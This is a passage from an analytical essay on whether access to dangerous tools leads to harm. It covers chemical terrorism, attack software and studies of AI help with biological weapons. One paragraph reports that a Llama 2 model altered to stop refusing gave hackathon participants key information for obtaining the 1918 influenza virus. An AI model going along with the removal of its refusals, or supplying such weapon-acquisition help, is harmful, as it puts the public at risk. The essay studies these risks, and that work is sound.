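Terrorists used explosives about 280 times as often as chemicals, and guns about 150 times as often. A chemical attack killed one person on average, compared with nearly two for an attack with guns or explosives. Everyone counted in this table had decided to attack somebody, so a lack of violent people can't explain why so few of them used chemicals.

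Most of the chemicals were also fairly ordinary. Acid was the most common, with 52 attacks, and 27 attacks involved tear gas. Only four involved nerve agents, highly lethal chemicals that armies developed to disrupt the nervous system.

Analysts get different totals depending on how they define a chemical attack. Tin, Pepper and colleagues found 347 attacks and 921 deaths between 1970 and 2018. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* gives an average of seven deaths per attack, or about 2,000 in all. About two thirds of those deaths come from six nerve gas incidents. Even 2,000 deaths would be only 0.6% of the deaths from terrorism.

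Counting failed plots doesn't seem to make the number of attempts much larger. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) counted 434 chemical events between 1990 and 2020 in a separate database that includes plans and threats. That is about 14 a year worldwide, although some plots surely never became public.

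Chemicals look worse if we count injuries. The 292 attacks injured 13,267 people, about 45 per attack, compared with three for terrorism as a whole. But more than half of those injuries came from three attacks listed in *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*: 5,500 in Tokyo in 1995, 1,500 in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2016, and 500 in Matsumoto, Japan, in 1994. The Tokyo attack alone caused about 60% of terrorism injuries in East Asia over five decades, based on totals in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*.

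An average based on so few attacks could change sharply after one more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite research on chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack ten times as deadly is only about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, most of the expected deaths come from very large attacks that may not have happened yet, so fifty years with few deaths are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

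### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the attacks in Tokyo and Matsumoto, is the best evidence that a private group can make a military chemical weapon. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what the cult did, partly from interviews with members on death row. It is the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

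Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. It had about 1,300 members in 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* puts its assets at over a billion dollars. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, it acquired a Russian military helicopter and two drone aircraft, which it planned to use to attack Japanese cities. The cult spent about $7 million on the parliamentary election of 1990, in which its leader, Shoko Asahara, won 1,783 votes. It recruited at universities, and the people around Asahara included a physicist, a doctor, a virologist and a chemist.

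Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1989 its leader, Asahara, wanted to kill a lawyer who was investigating the cult, and asked which poison was the strongest. An aide named botulinum toxin. The cult had none, so its members broke into the lawyer's home and killed him, his wife and their baby son. The next year Aum produced what it believed was the toxin in bulk and tried to use it against targets that included two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody outside the cult noticed. One member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of botulism.

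Aum had much more success with chemical weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, took charge of the work in March 1993 and had made the nerve agent sarin by the end of the year, according to *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*. Aum released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13. Hospitals treated about 6,000 people after the Tokyo attack, but Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, puts the injured at "more than a thousand", probably because many of the patients were frightened rather than poisoned.

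Aum's case gives people who hold the access view a lot to worry about. Aum did this without a government's help and bought its equipment and materials on the open market, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the CNAS study, said at its launch that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow written instructions. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore protect people less against chemical weapons than against biological ones.

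Despite its money and staff, Aum killed 20 people in the two attacks. Tucker thinks a conventional bombing of the subway would probably have killed more. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh, who had one main accomplice and very little money, killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City. The gunman at Port Arthur killed 35 people on his own.

Aum's organisation partly explains this poor return. Wittes (2011) reprints the study's main observations in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. The leaders did most of the key work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with skills they lacked. Asahara gave power to favourites who were not always good judges of the science, and some of them exaggerated their progress to please him. The police were remarkably lax, but the cult still interrupted its work several times because it expected a raid.

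Aum might have killed far more people with more time. It built a sarin factory but never got it to work, so everything it used came from laboratories. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told Danzig's team that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He was in prison, recalling events from more than 15 years before, and the researchers warn that their informants' memories had gaps. But Aum had kept going through years of failure, and the researchers see such failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed.

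### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's failed chemical programme produced much less than Aum's. By the time al-Qaeda lost its Afghan bases in the American invasion of 2001, the programme had produced a few devices that might have worked.

Its allies in Iraq used chlorine that industry had already made. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* counts 15 chlorine attacks by Iraqi insurgents in 2006 and 2007, which killed 115 people and injured more than 850. The attacks also involved large explosions, which probably caused most of the deaths, so the total greatly overstates how many people the gas killed.

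Islamic State had advantages that neither Aum nor al-Qaeda had. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, including its university laboratories and factories, and for a time it governed millions of people. Between 2014 and 2016 it used chlorine and sulphur mustard, a blistering agent also used in the First World War.

The number of chemical attacks rose and fell roughly with Islamic State's territory. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) found an average of 6 attacks a year worldwide from 1970 to 2011 and 24.9 a year from 2011 to 2017, with many of the later ones in Iraq and Syria. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found a peak of 32 in 2016 and three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. Islamic State lost Mosul in 2017 and its last town in 2019.

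The timing suggests that holding territory matters a lot, since many of the group's members survived and presumably hated their enemies as much as before. But other kinds of terrorism also declined in those years, and Castro-Delgado and colleagues say the reasons for the fall are unclear. Even at its strongest, Islamic State killed most of its victims with guns and bombs.

### What governments have done

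Governments have killed far more people with chemicals than terrorists have. Iraq under Saddam Hussein used mustard and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the 1980–1988 war. In March 1988 its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the deaths that Tin and Ciottone found in fifty years of chemical terrorism. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The US government, which blamed the Syrian army, put the number at 1,429, although other estimates were much lower.

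Both governments had factories, trained staff and an air force, and neither had to hide from the police. Iraq also bought much of its equipment and materials from foreign companies. In response, Western governments set up the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their controls on such exports.

Their victims were also badly protected and couldn't retaliate with chemical weapons. Gas is much less useful against soldiers with masks. The usual estimate is that it killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Dozens of governments have had the industry to make chemical weapons since 1945, but only a handful have used them in war, so even among states, being able to make the weapons has not been enough to lead to their use.

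### Why terrorists rarely use chemicals

Technical difficulty explains why nerve agents are rare. Making one takes many hard steps, and among groups that wanted to kill on a large scale, only Aum clearly managed it without a state's help. But difficulty can't explain why cruder attacks are also rare. Throwing acid takes almost no skill, yet terrorists did it only about once a year worldwide, and they used chlorine about once every two years.

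Chemicals can also kill the person handling them. The danger may put off cautious people, who choose a gun instead and so never appear in a database of chemical attacks. It didn't stop Aum, which carried on despite repeated accidents, and someone planning a suicide attack has even less reason to care.

Iraq in 2007 is the best test of whether poor results put terrorists off chemical weapons. The insurgents had chlorine, knew how to kill with explosives and were willing to attack civilians. They tried chlorine for some months and then largely gave it up, while continuing to set off ordinary bombs. American and Iraqi forces also tightened their control of chlorine shipments, so poor results may not have been the only reason. But if gas had made the bombs much deadlier, the insurgents would surely have tried harder to get more of it. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged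 weapons over five decades* notes that terrorist attacks with knives and similar weapons, which are simpler still, have recently increased in several regions.

Many people also feel that poison gas is worse than other ways of killing, and the Tokyo attack is a test of how much this taboo holds terrorists back. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argued that the attack had weakened the taboo. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* pointed out that other groups might be discouraged instead, because such a rich cult had achieved so little.

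The following years fit that second prediction better. Chemical attacks stayed at an average of about six a year until 2011, and the later rise came with the wars in Iraq and Syria. DeLuca and colleagues found that nerve agents were used in 9.3% of attacks with a classifiable agent before September 11, 2001, and in 1.2% afterwards, which works out to about four attacks before and one after. If a taboo had been the main obstacle, breaking it should have produced more imitators.

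The taboo may still restrain groups that depend on public support. But the CNAS study found no evident resistance within Aum to moving from conventional weapons to germs and chemicals. Researchers can't tell how many groups reject gas as immoral without ever discussing it, because such groups leave no record of the decision.

Police matter most when a weapon takes a long time to make. Aum had to hide and stopped work whenever it feared a raid, while Islamic State had its own police and could work more openly. But Aum made the more lethal agent, so freedom from the police is not enough without the right chemist.

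On this evidence, difficulty and policing together are probably the main reasons nerve agents are rarely used. They also reinforce each other, because a group that has to hide finds it harder to recruit the experts it needs. The most likely reason cruder chemicals are rarely used is that guns and bombs are easier ways to kill. This conclusion rests on only a few groups, but if it is right, making guns and explosives very hard to get might lead more attackers to switch to chemicals.

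### The treaty as a control on access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, restricts chemicals according to how dangerous they are and how many honest people need them. Its three schedules work roughly as follows:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemical weapons and close relatives that have almost no peaceful use. A member state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
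- **Schedule 2** covers dangerous chemicals with some industrial uses, which companies generally make in modest amounts.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that have served as weapons or could help somebody make them, but that industry also needs in large quantities.

Companies that handle more than a set amount report it to their government, which declares the sites to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of them to check the declarations. Members may not supply chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2 to countries outside the treaty. These rules put the tightest limits on substances with few legitimate users and almost no limits on users of chlorine, which is broadly in line with Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio.

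The treaty also requires members to make chemical weapons a crime for people on their territory. Japan had no such law when Aum was making its weapons. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the police had evidence of what the cult was doing but couldn't prosecute, because no law specifically banned making poison gas. Japan passed a law against sarin the month after the Tokyo attack. An earlier ban could have let the police arrest Tsuchiya, the cult's chemist, before the attack.

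The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, monitored by OPCW inspectors. This matters because anyone who captures a depot gets finished weapons without having to complete any of the steps at which Aum failed. Syria joined the treaty after the Ghouta attack and declared about 1,300 tonnes. The last of this left the country in June 2014, the same month that Islamic State took Mosul. Without the treaty, Islamic State might well have obtained some of it.

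Inspectors can only supervise the destruction of weapons that a government declares or that they find themselves. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several chemical attacks carried out after Syria joined the treaty. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union, and the British government blamed Russian military intelligence. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

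The treaty doesn't explain much of the rarity of chemical terrorism either. Attacks were already rare for decades before it took effect in 1997, and they became about four times as frequent after 2011. The fall in nerve agent attacks, from about four to one, is consistent with the treaty having helped, but it could easily be chance. The treaty may also have prevented attacks that nobody can count, because the database doesn't include would-be attackers who give up when a supplier refuses to sell to them.

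## Software: what happens when anyone can copy the tool?

A supplier can refuse to sell someone a toxic chemical, but once a program is on the internet, anyone can copy it. The harm done with software mostly doesn't follow the number of people with access, though software is where such a link should be clearest. Very few of the people who could download an attack tool ever attack anyone, and the damage depends at least as much on how many computers still have the flaw the tool exploits.

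### One expert, many users, many targets

Anyone who gets a free copy of a program also benefits from its author's skill. An expert may spend months finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it, but a novice can then run that program with little of the tacit knowledge that a biological weapon requires.

Someone with an exploit can try it on thousands of computers in a night, while a gunman has to be near each victim. But a patch protects a computer against every copy of the exploit, an advantage that defenders don't have against rifles.

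Suppose 100,000 computers share a flaw, and 1,000 people have a program that automatically attacks every computer with that flaw. If the police arrest 999 of these people, the last one can still attack all 100,000 computers. By contrast, arresting 999 of every 1,000 people who were going to shoot somebody would prevent nearly all the shootings. If owners patch 90,000 of the computers, only 10,000 remain open to attack, even if all 1,000 attackers are still free.

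The example assumes that attacking one more computer takes no effort. When criminals have to search a company's files and negotiate a ransom, each can handle only so many victims, so the number of criminals matters again.

### SATAN

In March 1995 the security experts Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced that they would give away SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a program that checked the computers on a network for known flaws. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) collects the reactions. An analyst at the research firm Dataquest compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran of computer security, compared it to handing out rocket launchers and thought the internet was about to be wrecked. Even Farmer expected serious damage to some people. He lost his job at Silicon Graphics, a computer maker,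 over his plans.

People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times in the first few weeks. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true yet. Almost twenty years later, Farmer said in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) that the internet had survived.

The statistics from the time support him. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, analysed the records of CERT/CC, the American centre to which people reported break-ins. The number of incidents had been growing by 41% to 62% a year, but it fell slightly from 1994 to 1995. The centre's own count, in *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*, rose by 3%, from 2,341 to 2,412. Some of the slowdown came from changes in reporting, because more organisations were dealing with break-ins themselves or telling other response teams. But Howard estimated that victims reported nearly all severe incidents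 to the centre, so a disaster on the scale Parker predicted would have shown up in the records.

SATAN added little to what attackers could already do. Other people had already published all the flaws it looked for, although The Independent reported that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find them. Venema and Farmer wrote that intruders already had much more capable tools. This suggests that defenders had more to gain from SATAN than attackers did, but many did not take the opportunity. In December 1996, when SATAN had been available for free for 20 months, Farmer published a survey of 1,734 computers that ran websites for banks, newspapers, federal agencies and other organisations (*Conclusions and Recommendations*, Farmer 1996). About 65% had significant security problems, compared with 33% of a random group, and almost a third could be broken into with hardly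 any effort.

### Metasploit

Metasploit exploits flaws, whereas SATAN only pointed them out. HD Moore, who worked for a company that tested its clients' security, released the first version in October 2003 with 11 exploits. He wanted one well-organised program to replace the jumble of unreliable scripts that testers used. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that experienced developers dismissed the second version as a toy for "script kiddies", novices who run attack programs that they couldn't have written. Josh Corman took such novices more seriously and in 2011 formulated "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the same rate as Metasploit (quoted in Rich, 2013, *Shattered Windows*).

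In InformationWeek's *Q&A*, Moore defended publishing exploits, saying he usually waited for a patch but made exceptions when a company was very slow. Nobody knows how many of Metasploit's users were criminals. It had about 33,000 users when the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009, and between 200,000 and 300,000 a month within a year or two, by Moore's estimate in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019).

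In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for signs of script kiddies in four years of records from decoy computers at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against their own decoy, noted the traffic each one produced, and searched the records for matching traffic. Attacks peaked within about a day of an exploit's release and largely stopped a day or two later. If thousands of novices had been hearing about new exploits from one another, the attacks should have built up and died away over weeks. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that small, well-organised groups were watching for each release and trying it on the whole internet at once.

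Part of this pattern comes from their method. They mostly kept only traffic that peaked within five days of a release, to screen out unrelated activity, and this would also exclude a slow build-up. A looser filter still showed a sharp burst, so the finding is probably right about large-scale scanning. But the decoys would miss a novice who used Metasploit only against a former employer.

There is also evidence that novices use packaged attacks. In the summer of 1997, scripts that automatically exploited a flaw in mail servers began to circulate on hacking mailing lists. One network-monitoring operation then counted 285 attempts over three months to use the flaw. An earlier official warning about the flaw had not caused a comparable rise, so the scripts seem to have attracted people who could not or would not write their own.

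### Most flaws go unused

Companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covered 237,687 published flaws. Attackers had tried to exploit about 6% of these, according to Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, and fewer than one exploit in 20 reached more than a tenth of organisations. The share is lower for recent flaws, partly because attackers have had less time to use them. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found evidence that attackers had exploited 0.5% of 63,862 flaws published between January 2024 and September 2025.

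Attacks are also spread very unevenly among the flaws that do get used. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a study of about 20 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. Two accounted for millions of attacks, while most of the others accounted for a few dozen each.

Publishing exploit code makes an attack more likely. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute estimated in *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018) that attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code existed. The code doesn't account for all of that difference, because programmers write exploits for flaws that attackers would want to use anyway, such as those in popular software, and sometimes write them after attacks have begun.

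Attackers leave most software flaws unused, even when exploit code is available. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. It recorded 884 flaws that attackers exploited for the first time that year, about 420 of them published in 2025. So at most about 4% of that year's flaws with exploit code were known to have been attacked by the end of the year. Many of the exploits were AI-generated, and some of these did not work, so the number of available exploits is an even worse guide to danger.

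The number of published flaws has since risen much faster than the number attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that publications rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%, to 495. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication, as in earlier years. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help.

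All of these figures miss attacks that nobody noticed, and exploitation often begins long after a flaw is published, so some of the 2026 flaws will cause trouble later. But attackers do not seem to have been short of flaws to begin with. The Cyentia Institute found that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. About fifty experts brought together in July 2025 for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) explained that criminals keep using old methods because those methods still make money.

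### Patches that arrive late

Old methods keep working partly because so many owners don't install patches. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers are known to use. The more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems in 2025, CyberScoop reports. Exploited flaws accounted for 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed and stolen passwords for 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

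Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. The figures below come from Verizon, Garrity and Google's security staff. Google's appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first exploitation (Google) | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
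| Share of exploited flaws in use by the day of publication (Garrity) | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Share of flaws on CISA's list fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

Google's figure is negative because, on average, attackers used a flaw a week before a patch existed. It differs from Garrity's 80 days because it is a mean counted from the patch, while Garrity's is a median counted from publication. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can greatly lower the mean. Attackers use roughly a quarter of exploited flaws before most defenders hear of them, and for those a patch can only limit the damage. For the rest, defenders usually have some weeks to act, but many of them don't use that time.

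### EternalBlue

The most expensive example of late patching began with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote and secretly used for years. Somebody got hold of it, and on 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it on the internet. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted around a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The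 White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

The patch was 59 days old when WannaCry appeared and 105 days old when NotPetya did. It would have stopped WannaCry almost completely. It was less useful against NotPetya, which had other ways to spread from a single unpatched machine to patched computers on the same company network.

The leak gave EternalBlue to anyone with an internet connection, and ordinary criminals used it, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. But the American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russian military intelligence. If they are right, two governments did most of the damage with a third government's tool. Both had skilled hackers who might have found another way to attack, so the leak was probably not responsible for the whole $10 billion. Still, knowing how many people could download EternalBlue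 would have helped very little in predicting who would use it or how much harm they would do.

### Attacks for sale

Criminals also sell attacks to people who would struggle to use even a ready-made program. On attack-for-hire websites, often called booters, a customer pays a few tens of dollars a month and names a target, and the site knocks it offline. Webstresser, which police closed in April 2018, had more than 136,000 registered users and had launched about four million attacks, according to Europol.

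Ransomware developers work similarly. They supply the program and a website for collecting payments, and "affiliates" break into companies and keep most of the ransom. For several years, LockBit was the largest of these operations. American prosecutors accuse it of extorting about $500 million from more than 2,500 victims.

When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found records of 194 affiliates. Of these, 75 had never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. So 114 affiliates seem to have earned nothing, even though they had LockBit's software. The ready-made software made attacks easier, but an affiliate still had to break into a company and frighten it into paying.

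People who only spend time around cybercrime do even less. Sergio Pastrana and colleagues studied one of the largest hacking forums in *Characterizing Eve* (2018) and concluded that the vast majority of users of such forums take part in minor misbehaviour at most. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), by Anh Vu and colleagues, found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, low-level hackers vandalised websites and knocked them offline in both countries, but most lost interest within a few weeks, even though they had the tools.

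Even a tiny share of a huge forum's members can be dangerous. Mirai was a program that took over poorly protected cameras and routers and used them to knock websites offline. Its creator published the code on Hack Forums in September 2016, and many others copied it. Three weeks after the code was published, an attack with Mirai made Twitter, Netflix and other major sites unreachable for much of a day.

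### What the police achieved

Police cannot recall a copied program, but they can close the services that make it easy to use. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared police actions against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, with five years of data on attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single site reduced attacks briefly. In December 2018 an FBI operation took down 15 sites and led to arrests, and it cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency also bought search advertisements to warn young people that booters were illegal. While the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets continued to rise.

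The effects of later operations didn't last as long. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examined two waves of takedowns in 2022 and 2023. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those in the second wave returned. The revived sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, but the number of attacks worldwide stayed down for only about six weeks.

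LockBit also had new servers running within a week of the seizure. It never regained its position, though, partly because the police had published its leader's name and shown affiliates that their records were no longer secret. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to less than $900 million in 2024. Other gangs took on some of LockBit's affiliates, and the number of victims named on ransomware websites did not fall.

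Use of Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that criminals often crack, has fallen more steeply. Google's staff found it in more than a quarter of their investigations in 2021 and in 2% in 2025. Microsoft, several police forces and the tool's maker spent much of that time shutting down servers that ran cracked copies. Their work probably contributed to the decline, but attackers also had plenty of other tools to switch to, so less use of Cobalt Strike doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks.

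### When governments tried to contain encryption

In the early 1990s the United States tried to control who could copy strong encryption software, which keeps messages secret. It classed the software as a munition and required exporters to have a licence, because officials wanted to keep the ability to read foreign communications.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP for free in June 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years on a case against him before dropping it in January 1996. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, since the export rules did not restrict printed matter, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.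 In January 2000, the US government removed most of the export restrictions.

The controls did have an effect, but mainly on people who weren't trying to evade them. American companies wanted to sell one product everywhere, but could easily export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a message protected by such a key in eight days. In his survey of websites the following year, Farmer called the 40-bit protection in Netscape's browser "a joke" and blamed the federal limit. Anyone who cared about secrecy could download PGP, but millions of ordinary users got whatever came with their browser. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that a large share of secure websites still accepted the weak encryption, which left their visitors open to attack.

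Defenders of the policy could reply that it delayed strong encryption for most people by several years, and that intelligence agencies valued the delay. They may be right, because many criminals also use whatever encryption comes with their browser. But a control of this kind restrains companies that sell a product under their own name, and does hardly anything to stop people copying a file that somebody has already published. Encryption is also a poor model for attack software in one respect, because its main use is protection. The export rules therefore exposed many people to harm in order to keep strong encryption from a few. A similar rule for a program useful only to attackers would be no easier to enforce, but it would harm honest users much less.

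## AI models: do they turn access into ability?

Someone who copies an attack program benefits from its author's skill, but only for the one job the program does. An AI model might offer the same benefit for almost any job. If it does, everyone with a chatbot will be closer to being able to make a weapon, including nerve agents and biological weapons, which have stayed rare partly because they are hard to make. They will stay about as hard to make if models only repeat what people could already look up.

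So far, AI models have helped novices more with work on a screen than with work at a laboratory bench. Novices with AI write much better laboratory plans than novices without it, but in the largest trial of actual laboratory work, they didn't complete the tasks more often. Most of these results come from 2025 models, and models have improved a lot since then.

### Information or skill?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguished skill that people could put into words, but usually teach in person, from skill that nobody can explain. A textbook supplies very little of either. A chatbot may supply some of the first kind, because a user can describe or photograph a failed experiment and get advice about that particular failure, much as a student would from a supervisor. The user still has to practise to gain the second kind.

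How much AI models can help depends on how much of the necessary skill can be explained. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a December 2025 RAND paper that safety assessors exaggerate how much of it can't be. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites their finding that current models can guide users through the technical processes involved in developing biological weapons. That finding is about the quality of the guidance, so it doesn't show whether users could carry out the work.

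### Expertise and materials

Better advice helps most where a lack of expertise was the main obstacle. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous capabilities, applies this to different weapons. A biological weapon requires deep technical understanding, but according to the essay, a private group could afford the other costs. A nuclear weapon requires enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, which remain expensive however much the builders know, whereas attack software requires almost nothing except expertise.

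Suppose a biological project costs $1 million, including $900,000 for experts, and a nuclear project costs $1 billion, including $100 million for experts. If AI made all of that expertise free, the biological project would cost $100,000 and the nuclear one would still cost $900 million. Many more groups could then afford the biological project, but hardly any more could afford the nuclear one.

Using a gun takes so little expertise that a chatbot adds very little to what a person can do with one. Chemical weapons vary in how much skill and material they require. Almost anyone can misuse an industrial chemical crudely, but making a nerve agent takes both a trained chemist and materials that governments control. According to the essay, expertise can sometimes make up for a missing material, so the limits on skill and materials aren't fully separate.

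"Expertise" also covers several things that AI may affect differently. Aum Shinrikyo lacked knowledge, as the essay points out, but bad management and fear of the police also held it back. Montague considers realistic testing the hardest step in developing a new biological weapon, and that is not a problem of materials or existing knowledge. The argument is therefore most convincing for software, where a model can do the work itself, and least certain for biology, where a person has to carry out the model's advice.

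### Early experiments with ideas and plans

The first widely discussed experiment used drug-design software, not a chatbot. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported setting their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers did not make any of them.

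The experiment showed that ideas for chemical weapons had become extremely easy to generate, but terrorists never lacked ideas. A group that can't make a nerve agent that armies have known about for decades gains little from a list of thousands of new ones. A state with good chemists might gain more, because a new agent could evade detectors or fall outside a treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

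In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon with Meta's Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The ordinary version of the model mostly refused to help, but a version that the organisers had altered to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. The hackathon showed that people could remove a model's refusals. It didn't measure how much the model's answers added to an ordinary search, because no group worked with the internet alone.

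*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared plans for a biological attack from teams that had only the internet with plans from teams that also had a chatbot. Twelve teams of three took part, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. All the plans had serious flaws, and experts' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, though, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

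### Written work since 2025

Later studies found much larger effects on written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that novices using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as novices with only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that company trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

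In a larger study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who couldn't (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the people with AI got most of the answers wrong.

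Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become better biologists. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Some novices evidently ignored good advice or wrote poor prompts, and more practised users might have gained more.

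The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how well non-experts write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. News reports described this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times as many.

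In Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model, an attack that takes many steps is more likely to come from people who already have training. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. They scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 without it, although nobody produced a plan that the assessors considered fully workable. The percentage increase is smaller than the one for novices, but it may add more danger, because a trained biologist is much more likely to be able to carry out the protocol.

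### Work by hand

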